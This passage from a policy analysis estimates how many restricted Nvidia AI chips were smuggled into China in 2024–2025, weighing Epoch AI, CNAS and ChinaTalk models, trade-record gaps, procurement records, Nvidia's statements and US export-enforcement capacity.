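That is near the model's median but supports it only weakly. The stated stock came from only one of the three sites, some listings were probably fake, and stock on a given day is not the same as a year's sales. Grunewald and Fist treat the search mainly as evidence that a market exists. They are less careful when they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Their model has a median of 140,000, but its interval is so wide that the probability of at least 100,000 is roughly 60%. The phrase they use elsewhere, "more likely than not", fits that probability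 better.

Epoch AI used the same two inputs for its own resale estimate, with several changes. It widened the vendor range for 2025 to between 20 and 200, because fewer reports that year gave a number. For April to July 2025, when the H20 restriction was pushing buyers towards smuggled chips, it raised the high end of sales per vendor to an annual rate of 40,000 chips. The Financial Times had reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth in that period.

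Epoch also corrected for Chinese buyers who arrange their own imports without a visible seller. It assumed about 82% of smuggled chips pass through the visible market, with a 90% interval from 57% to 96%. Dividing the visible total by 0.82 raises it by 22%.

Epoch's last change was to let vendors share some of the market's ups and downs while also varying individually. This is a compromise between two simpler models. Drawing one average for the whole market makes all vendors have good or bad years together, which produces too wide an interval. If each vendor's sales vary independently, good and bad years cancel out across dozens of vendors and the interval becomes too narrow. With the compromise, the median estimate for resale is about 700,000 H100e over the two years, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

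### Counting known diversions

The diversion method starts with chips outside China that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain. Epoch's database holds 12 cases, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 H100e, or 89%.

Epoch AI makes two general corrections. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, so it keeps about 80% of the alleged amount, with a 90% interval from 61% to 94%. And because much smuggling never comes to light, it divides by the detection rate, the share that prosecutors or journalists have uncovered. Its median for that rate is about 25%. Applied directly to the alleged total, the two corrections give

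282,000 × 0.80 / 0.25 ≈ 902,000 H100e.

The published median for the diversion method is only about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the gap arises because this quotient omits the discounts that Epoch applies to individual cases, before the general corrections, according to how strong the evidence is that the chips arrived. The Super Micro indictment gives a firm figure of $510 million for servers that reached China, but it also alleges that most of the $2.5 billion worth went there, so Epoch assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The evidence on Megaspeed is a gap between import records and an inventory, so Epoch assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips reached China.

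The midpoints of these ranges show how much the discounts remove:

| Case | Alleged H100e | Share assumed to have arrived | H100e at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 141,000 | 50–100% | 105,750 |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 0–100% | 55,500 |
| Ten smaller cases | 30,000 | no discount here | 30,000 |
| Total | 282,000 | | 191,250 |

The quotient is now 191,250 × 0.80 / 0.25 = 612,000, so the discounts on two cases account for more than three quarters of the gap. The remaining 80,000 or so probably comes from discounts on smaller cases and from skewed distributions, for which multiplying medians is only approximate.

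### Combining the two results

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so the diversion and resale methods should give the same total. When a Chinese company buys through its own shell company, Epoch AI counts the handover from the shell to the parent as the resale. The two methods' medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are close given how wide both intervals are.

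Epoch combines the two models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion model because its figures come from specific cases. The resulting median is 660,000, still closer to the other model's 700,000 than to the diversion model's 530,000, because the distributions are lopsided. For example, if two methods each give 300,000, 600,000 or 1.5 million with equal probability, each has a median of 600,000. But if their errors are independent, the averages of the nine equally likely pairs have a median of 900,000, because a high draw raises the average more than a low draw lowers it. Epoch acknowledges that this effect raises its own median.

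Averaging also narrows the interval. The blended range of 290,000 to 1.6 million starts higher than either method's own range, because averaging lets an error in one method offset an error in the other. If both methods share the same error, the narrowing is unjustified. Picking one of the models at random for each draw would be more cautious. The median would then fall between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval would run from about 200,000 to 2 million.

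The low end matters because Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 H100e reached China. After the discounts in the table and the 80% correction, the known cases come to about 153,000 H100e. The total exceeds 300,000 only if these cases account for about half or less of the smuggling. That is likely but not almost certain, and the diversion model's 90% interval extends down to 180,000.

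### The published estimates side by side

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, extends the CNAS estimate by a year. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria ran a simulation for 2025 that accounted for the H20 restriction, the arrival of Blackwell chips and reported cases. His median estimate was initially 240,000 H100e. After the indictment in the Super Micro case became public, he raised the lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000.

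The table uses the figures in Epoch's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets. The 136,000 for 2024 is the CNAS estimate, which CNAS rounds to 140,000.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
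| Epoch AI, blended | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI, blended | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI, blended | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | 2024–25 | – | 530,000 (180,000–1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI, resale only | 2024–25 | – | 700,000 (230,000–2.3 million) |

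The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on H100e because they are based on different mixes of chips. For 2024, CNAS assumes that about 67% of the smuggled chips were Hoppers and the rest were the much weaker A100s, while Epoch puts the Hopper share at about 83%. For 2025, Epoch assumes more Blackwells than ChinaTalk does, citing the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times' finding that B200s were the most sought-after chips on the Chinese market.

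ChinaTalk's two-year total of 452,000 H100e depends on the assumed mix of chips smuggled in 2024. It counts all 140,000 chips from that year as one H100e each, on the argument that smugglers would choose the best chips available. With the CNAS mix, those chips come to only 103,000 H100e, which would lower the two-year total to about 415,000.

ChinaTalk's cumulative interval also adds the ends of the annual intervals, giving 17,500 + 176,000 = 193,500 at the lower end and 780,000 + 565,000 = 1,345,000 at the upper end. This is correct only if both years' estimates are wrong in the same direction and to the same degree. For 2025 alone, on the other hand, the interval looks too narrow. The upper end is about three times the lower end, compared with 45 times in CNAS's 2024 estimate. The evidence improved between the two years, but the median rose 30% after one piece of news, which suggests the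 range should be wider.

### How much depends on the detection rate

No one has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI based its median estimate of that share on other crimes, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these closer analogies than drug smuggling because chip smuggling also leaves financial records. It also notes that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment, since investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier deals.

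An important weakness of this analogy is that nobody has inspected a random sample of exported AI chips, whereas a tax agency can audit a random sample of returns to learn how much evasion its ordinary audits miss. American investigators also cannot get access to most of the buyers' books. The detection rate for tax evasion depends on how hard the agency looks, and BIS has far fewer investigators than a tax service. The true detection rate for chips could be well below 25%, or well above it if a few very large schemes account for most of the volume, since large schemes are harder to hide.

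The middle column below applies the 80% reporting correction to all 282,000 alleged H100e, and the right-hand column applies it to the 191,250 that remain after the case discounts.

| Detection rate | Without case discounts | With case discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,256,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 902,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

If the cases reported in newspapers cover 80% of the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, little smuggling went unreported. If they cover only 10%, the estimated total is eight times larger, and most investigators missed most of the trade.

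The rows for 60% and 80% are both included because Epoch's page gives two ranges for the detection rate. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%. The medians are almost the same, at 25% and 24.5%, so the discrepancy hardly affects the central estimate, but it does affect the low end. Scaling the published diversion median of 530,000 gives about 166,000 H100e at a detection rate of 80% and about 221,000 at 60%. Uncertainty about the other inputs should push the bottom of the interval below the figure for detection alone, so an upper limit of 80% would have put it below 166,000. The published interval starts at 180,000, so the simulation probably used 10% to 60%.

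Applying a single detection rate to all cases is a strong assumption. At 25%, the calculation with case discounts implies about 460,000 H100e of undiscovered smuggling, equivalent to more than three schemes of Super Micro's full alleged size. Schemes that large could have gone undetected, as could a very large number of small ones. If investigators and journalists have found half of the volume in the largest schemes but only a tenth of the volume in small ones, the two big cases scale up to 258,000 H100e and the ten small ones to 240,000, for a total of about 500,000. If they have already found all of the largest schemes, the total falls to about 370,000.

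The detection rate also changes over time. According to Epoch AI, BIS placed a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors made the case public, and other investigations of deals from 2024 and 2025 may still be under way. As these become public, the detected share of smuggling in those years will rise. Adding the new cases without also raising the 25% detection rate will inflate the estimate, because each newly discovered chip will also add three chips that were never smuggled.

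### Unproven allegations and double counting

The estimate also depends on what one believes about each large case, because there are so few of them. If every Megaspeed chip is accounted for, the diversion calculation falls from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100e. If no more than $510 million of Super Micro's servers reached China, the amount prosecutors firmly allege, it falls to about 366,000.

The estimate could also rise. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* mentions a report that a former Megaspeed executive helped bring about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, mostly H100s and H200s. Replacing the Megaspeed entry with that number would nearly double the estimate, to about 1.2 million H100e. There is good reason to wait for evidence before making that change, because 240,000 is far more than the 136,000 processors that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported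 in total.

Double counting is a smaller problem for Epoch than it may seem. The $1 billion worth of chips reported by the Financial Times, about 44,000 H100e by Epoch's conversion, may overlap with the servers in the Super Micro indictment. But Epoch uses the newspaper's figure on the resale side of its analysis and the indictment on the diversion side, and never adds the two together. It also checked whether Megaspeed might be the unnamed company in the indictment and concluded that they appear to be different firms with different suppliers.

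The risk of double counting is greater within the resale method. A broker in Shenzhen may sell 500 chips to another broker, who sells them to a data centre. If both brokers tell a reporter that they sold 500 chips, a model that multiplies vendors by sales counts 1,000. Most of the Chinese sellers journalists interviewed said they worked with several distributors, so chains like this are probably common. None of the estimates explicitly corrects for them.

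### Figures from officials, Nvidia and industry analysts

Others have also given figures, usually without a method outsiders can inspect. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, from October 2026, cites a Bloomberg report that US officials think China has already smuggled more than 115,000 restricted chips. Read as a minimum, this figure is consistent with every median in the table.

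Nvidia's figure is much lower. A spokesperson said that diversion came to less than half of one percent "in recent court cases", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Counting only diversion that has reached a court amounts to assuming a detection rate of 100%. If only 25% of diversion were detected, half of one percent would become 2%. Epoch's median corresponds to about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so the two estimates differ more over undetected smuggling than over the known cases.

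At the high end, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. It did not publish a chip count, but Tom's Hardware calculated one from the chips' rated power, getting about 2.1 million if all were H200s at 700 watts, or 1.5 million if all were B200s at 1,000 watts. These counts may be too high, because servers also need power for processors, memory, networking and fans. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes that equipment, and it doubles the power needed per chip, the count falls to about 1.1 million H200s or 750,000 B200s. That is 1.1 million or 1.9 million H100e respectively, around the upper part of Epoch's interval, though SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of another year of smuggling.

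### How independent the estimates are

The agreement between the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many of their sources. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI takes its 2024 vendor range and usual sales range from the same CNAS paper. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both rely on the Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times' investigation. The researchers also know one another's work well, and Epoch AI thanks Grunewald, Fist and Zakaria for their feedback. If the 70 distributors in the Wall Street Journal's reporting were mostly bluffing in 2024, all three estimates would be too high.

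Epoch's diversion and resale methods are more independent of each other than the three publications are. Five cases appear in both, but they involve only about 9,300 chips. The diversion total comes mainly from an indictment and trade records, and the resale total mainly from interviews with sellers. Both methods rely on what journalists and prosecutors managed to find. If chips entered China by a route that avoided both the open market and the companies American investigators were watching, neither method would count them, except through the allowance Epoch made by judgement in each.

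On 30 April 2026, Epoch AI added its smuggling estimates to its public dataset on who owns the world's AI chips, according to its *Changelog*. China's total in later versions therefore already includes smuggled chips, so adding them again would count them twice, and the total can't independently confirm the smuggling estimate. Customs records offer a more independent test. A September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a pattern in them consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

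## Checking the estimates against trade and procurement records

Researchers can check the estimates against customs declarations and government purchasing notices, which do not depend on interviews with smugglers or on American prosecutors. Traders and purchasing offices file these records for taxes, statistics and budgets. But smugglers fill in some of these forms, and few require the filer to name the chip inside a machine.

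### Malaysia's missing server exports

Most international shipments are recorded twice, as an export by one country and as an import by another. A mirror comparison checks these records against each other. If the importing country records much more than the exporting country, some of the goods may have left under a false description or without an export declaration. Economists have long used such gaps to study tariff evasion.

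In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for servers sent from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling.

The gap is in the direction one would expect from smuggling. Selling smuggled chips is legal in China, so an importer there has little reason to lie to Chinese customs, but the exporter has good reason to avoid leaving a record that American investigators could later request.

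Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport show how such a gap can arise. In June 2026 customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the airport's free trade zone. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, the shippers had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop. On 15 October officers found 30 more, declared as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If these servers had reached China and the importer had declared them correctly, China would have recorded server imports that were missing from Malaysia's record of server exports. But officials identified the destination only as another Asian country, and the two shipments together were worth about $25 million, less than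 1% of Epoch's gap.

Turning the gap into chips requires a price. Epoch AI puts the alleged Super Micro diversion at $2.5 billion for about 80,000 chips, or $31,250 per chip including its share of the server. At that price,

$3.2 billion / $31,250 ≈ 102,000 chips.

Using other prices gives different chip counts. Hao Global paid $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards, according to The Wire China, and each board holds up to eight chips. The 30 servers seized in October were worth about $407,000 each, and the calculation below assumes each held eight chips.

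| Source of the price | Price per chip | Chips in a $3.2 billion gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global's H100 boards | $22,500 | 142,000 |
| Aperia case in Epoch's database (H100s) | $25,000 | 128,000 |
| Super Micro case | $31,250 | 102,000 |
| Servers seized in October 2026 | $50,800 | 63,000 |

The count in the first row is probably too high, because a board costs less than a complete server. All the counts would also fall if Chinese importers declared the black-market prices they paid. Epoch notes that resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, which would reduce the 102,000 chips to between 51,000 and 68,000. So if the whole gap is smuggled AI servers, it amounts to perhaps 50,000 to 140,000 chips, or between a tenth and a third of Epoch's modelled median of 466,000 for the same two years. That share is plausible, since this is only one of several routes.

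### Innocent reasons for the gap

An innocent explanation has to account for both why the servers could lawfully go to China and why Malaysia did not record them as exports to China.

Customs codes classify a server as a type of computer, whatever chips it contains, so the $3.8 billion may include many ordinary machines that need no licence. It may also include H20 servers, which needed no American licence until April 2025. Epoch estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before then. If less than a fifth of them had come through Malaysia, that would account for the whole gap.

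The second has several possible answers. Countries commonly leave goods in transit out of their export statistics, and a server transferred between planes in a free trade zone may never formally enter Malaysia. Exporters also record the last destination they know of, while importers usually record the country where the goods were made. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a trader in Hong Kong, who resells it to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, notes that UN trade data count Hong Kong separately from China. This explanation is innocent only if the server contains no controlled chips, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

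Differences in valuation matter much less. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values leave them out. Even if those costs added 10%, they would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion by only $60 million.

More detailed customs data could narrow the possibilities. Data on Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would show how much of the gap indirect trade could explain. The average declared value per machine would help distinguish ordinary servers from eight-chip AI servers, which cost far more, at $200,000 to $400,000 each. It would be less useful for distinguishing legal H20 servers from illegal H100 servers.

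The absence of a gap would be weak evidence against smuggling. A smuggler who describes servers as components in both the export and import declarations leaves no gap. A server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia might not appear in this comparison either, because China would count it as an import from Taiwan if the importer declared its origin correctly.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

Taiwan makes many of the world's AI servers, so a jump in its exports to a transit country may mean that large amounts of hardware are arriving there. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* puts the April figure at $2.74 billion.

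The second headline describes these goods as GPUs, the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI. But Taiwan's trade agency published the figures for heading 8471, which covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive servers. A sudden jump of more than a billion dollars a month probably consists largely of AI servers, since few other computers are valuable enough to produce it. Even so, this shows only what arrived in Malaysia, not where it went next.

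The timing fits several explanations. Exports to Malaysia had first jumped in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its controls on China, as one would expect if Chinese buyers were looking for another way to get chips. In April 2025 the compute governance researcher Lennart Heim suggested that the new surge might be a rush before the AI Diffusion Rule, then due to take effect on 15 May, or that Malaysian firms might be processing the hardware before shipping it elsewhere.

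Malaysia also had real demand of its own. Data centres there had attracted more than $25 billion of investment in 18 months, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Server builders were expanding too. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that Super Micro's new plant in Johor state could ship up to 5,000 server racks a month. Such a plant might re-export the parts and machines it receives to customers anywhere in the world.

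Chinese companies used some of the servers that stayed in Malaysia. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia servers and planned to take the finished models home. Chinese demand of this kind raises Taiwan's exports without any chips entering China.

Mexico is a useful comparison because its server imports from Taiwan have surged without making it a leading suspect in smuggling to China. Those imports reached $28.4 billion in the first half of 2026, already above the $15.1 billion for all of 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Taiwan's total exports were growing almost everywhere by then. Business Today's *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (2026) gives annual growth of 42% to Southeast Asia, 45% to South Korea and 35% to Europe. A surge in one country's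 imports therefore suggests diversion only if it stands out from this general growth.

Taiwan's hardware shipments to Malaysia stood out in early 2025, but most of that hardware probably did not go on to China as recorded server imports. The shipments in January, March and April alone came to $5.7 billion, while China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two full years. The rest may have stayed in Malaysia, gone to other countries or entered China under another origin or description.

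The Malaysian government's first inquiry did little to settle the matter. In July 2025 the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul, said investigators had found no evidence of smuggling and attributed the suspicion to Malaysia's growing data centre industry, according to The Vibes. A month earlier, his ministry had explained that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled items under Malaysian law, according to The Star's *Miti on the lookout for legal breaches in AI chip probe* (2025). Inspectors therefore had no export permits to check until Malaysia introduced them that July.

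### Chips named in contracts and shipping records

Some documents do name the chip. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched for such documents in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. Its study of 9 September 2026, C4ADS (2026), found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. That is about $30,000 per chip, close to the price implied by the Super Micro case.

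The contracts for these purchases are dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. Buyers often included the chips in large orders with many other products, and the sellers were often regional resellers without a licence to sell Nvidia products. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes one contract in which a state-owned institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s.

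An awarded contract is good evidence that a named institution agreed to buy a named chip, but it does not show when or how the chip entered China. The United States did not restrict the A100 until October 2022, so those four could have come from older, legal stock. The same is true of the A800, a version that Nvidia designed for China and could sell there without a licence until October 2023. Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded its tender for two A800s, so the tender shows only that the university wanted them. A contract for an H100 is stronger evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia began shipping that chip at about the time the controls took effect.

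C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. One Hong Kong company, Profit New Limited, accounted for $8.7 million in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, so almost two thirds of the total depends on those entries being correct. Some of the high-value records lacked weights and freight costs and had suspiciously round values. Vietnam also has chip-testing facilities, which give some shipments a legitimate reason to pass through.

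The "billions" in that headline are Megaspeed's total Nvidia imports into Southeast Asia, which Tom's Hardware treats as hardware that went to China.

At $31,250 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 430 chips. Adding the 56 from the contracts gives fewer than 500, about a thousandth of Epoch's median. This gap does not seriously contradict the estimate, because the search could never have found most of the chips in the modelled total. Unlike public institutions, private companies, which are probably the largest buyers, do not have to publish their purchases. The contracts cover less than seven months, and C4ADS counted only chips that a document named explicitly, so it would have missed a shipment labelled "computer components". C4ADS considers it almost certain that its findings understate the true volume.

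The count would probably be about as small whether smugglers had moved 50,000 chips or a million. It can show that some restricted chips reach China, but it can't help choose between the published estimates.

Other searches have similar limits. In an earlier search, in 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for the New York Times. Tom's Hardware puts the chips it found at $6.48 million over several years. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, traced six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth only $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. Some of these shipments may be among the 50 that C4ADS found, so adding the two sets together could count them twice.

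Military demand for AI chips is easier to document than supply to the military. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, describes more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and a network of 374 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the New York Times found in such records about 500 attempts by military units to obtain Nvidia hardware. The records begin in 2019, three years before the controls, and an attempt does not establish that the hardware was delivered. Capacity's *Chinese universities bought restricted AI servers* (2026) reports that Reuters found completed purchases by four universities of Super Micro servers with restricted chips, but could not establish where the servers had come from.

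### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia knows more about its sales than any outside researcher, so its statements deserve attention, though it has a commercial interest in looser controls. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained that there was no evidence of diversion. That May he argued that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in anyone's pocket or backpack, a remark quoted in NDTV Profit's *Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials*. The weight does not rule out air freight, which is how the 72 servers reached Kuala Lumpur.

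By October 2026 Nvidia had moved from denying diversion to minimising it. In a statement to MIT Technology Review, relayed by Infobae, it said the diversion that authorities and the media had uncovered was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

Whether Nvidia's description is true depends on which allegations one accepts. Epoch's database of known cases adds up to about a quarter of the computing power that China had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025, which is a significant amount. If one counts only the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China, the total falls to about 29,000 H100e, or 2.5% of that computing power. Nvidia's description is defensible based on the smaller figure, but that figure leaves out most of what the Super Micro indictment alleges.

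Huang went further on 1 December 2026, when House members questioned him behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours. He mostly answered that he did not recall or did not know, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). But Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, said Huang had dropped his argument that smuggling was "fake news", according to The Korea Times' *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China* (2026).

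These are lawmakers' accounts of a closed session, but Huang made much the same concession publicly before the Senate two days later. He still denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. Both denials concern what Nvidia knew or believed, so they could be sincere even if the chips are in China. His admission does not establish the scale, since "some" chips could mean the roughly 16,000 that $510 million would buy, or several hundred thousand.

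## Investigating and punishing violations with a small agency

To punish anyone for sending chips to China, investigators have to show who sent them and what that person knew, and a fine is worth little unless they can also find the money. BIS leads most of this work. Its enforcement unit has 299 positions, and its staff also handle cases about aircraft parts, machine tools and guns.

### From a warning sign to a penalty

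The Megaspeed investigation shows how a case develops. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department's monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. A month later, BIS agents visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Singapore law enforcement officials went with them because American agents have no police powers there. The Justice Department then took the lead.

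Prosecutors gather further evidence by subpoena, often from companies they do not suspect. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reported in December 2026 that prosecutors had sought information from Nvidia about Megaspeed and the Super Micro servers. They regard Nvidia as a witness. Either investigation could still end without new charges.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also act without a court. It can send a warning letter, impose a civil penalty, or issue a denial order barring a convicted exporter from further exports. Its *Annual Report to Congress* lists the totals for fiscal 2025, which ended that September: 455 warning letters, 53 administrative cases, 29 denial orders and 65 criminal convictions. BIS also detained 705 shipments and seized 232. These figures cover all controlled goods, so the conviction total is a poor guide to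 how many chip smugglers get caught. The report's list of convictions opens with a money-laundering scheme for Russian businesses and a heroin and fentanyl case involving drones.

The government can add a company to the Entity List without proof of smuggling, so a listing should come much sooner than a trial. But Megaspeed was not added until 17 months after the visit in Singapore.

Criminal cases usually take years, as the defence lawyer David Rybicki explains in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Tommy Shad English ordered $170 million worth of servers in October 2023 for a scheme with Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng. The arrests came 29 months later. Alan Hao Hsu, by contrast, pleaded guilty within a year of his first shipments. He lived in Texas, and agents had stopped some of his chips in Atlanta, so both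 he and the goods were within their reach.

### Budget, staff and checks abroad

American fiscal years begin on 1 October and are named for the year they end. The 2025 total below comes from Grunewald and Fist. The 2025 enforcement figure comes from *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, testimony by Peters (2026), who heads BIS's enforcement unit. The later enforcement figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony by Kessler (2026), the under secretary who runs BIS. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* gives the totals for 2026 and the 2027 request. The last two rows come from the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

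| Fiscal year | BIS in total | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $191 million | $87 million |
| 2026 | $235 million | $122 million |
| 2027, president's request | $450 million | $301 million |
| 2027, House committee bill | $450 million | – |
| 2027, Senate committee bill | $414 million | – |

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. A stopgap measure keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, a 24 November 2026 note from the law firm Akin. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may prefer to settle the budget then.

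Congress may not grant the full $450 million. For 2026, the White House asked for $313 million, an increase of $122 million, and Congress granted $44 million of that increase. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security planned $158 million for enforcement under its defence-related heading alone, but the enforcement unit received $122 million.

The 2027 request would raise the number of enforcement positions from 299 to 669. The 370 new positions would be 290 agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026), and 57 people to work on leads and prosecutions, according to Mondaq. It is hard to say whether 370 is the right number. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked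 out its needs one budget at a time.

Far fewer people work abroad, where diversion happens. BIS had 11 export control officers at foreign posts in July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), which reported on a bill to require at least 20. A year later Kessler put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25 and asked for 65. The two counts may cover different jobs, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Neither Kessler's testimony nor the annual report shows how many work in Southeast Asia. Gerut mentions funding for new officers in Taiwan, where many AI servers are built, and in Finland.

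BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, an average of 25 per country across all controlled products. Only 54 took place before shipment. Officers at embassies and consulates made about 88% of the checks, or roughly 1,620. If 11 officers made these checks, each averaged about 147 a year, or nearly three a week. At that pace, an officer can confirm that a building exists and has some boxes in it, but would struggle to examine several thousand servers.

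If 25 people shared the 1,620 checks, each made about 65. At that rate, BIS could make about 4,200 a year with 65 officials abroad. The officials could instead make fewer checks and spend longer on each, which may be better given that an officer was allegedly shown a warehouse full of dummies.

### Prosecutions for chips, fines for equipment and software

By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling, according to the Commerce and Justice departments. The best-known cases differ greatly in size and in how much hardware got through. The table includes the case of a California company owner accused of helping to smuggle over $300 million in servers. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported his arrest.

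| Case | Value | What happened to the hardware | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought | At least $510 million worth allegedly reached China | One guilty plea, one trial pending, one defendant who had not appeared in court by October |
| California company owner | Over $300 million | Allegedly smuggled to China | Arrested |
| English, Kelly and Zheng | $170 million for the first order | Two orders failed | Charged in March 2026 |
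| Hsu and Hao Global, Texas | $160 million | Agents stopped a large part | Guilty pleas |
| Florida | – | 400 A100s allegedly shipped, two further attempts stopped | Charged |

The values of the prosecuted cases add up to about $3.1 billion, four fifths of it from the Super Micro case. The total also includes $170 million worth of servers that never left the seller. Gerut reports that a company's compliance controls blocked that order, and that the group then tried and failed to buy 500 more servers. In the Florida case, officers stopped ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s. Because the prosecutions include hardware that compliance checks or officers stopped, adding up their values overstates how much hardware reached China.

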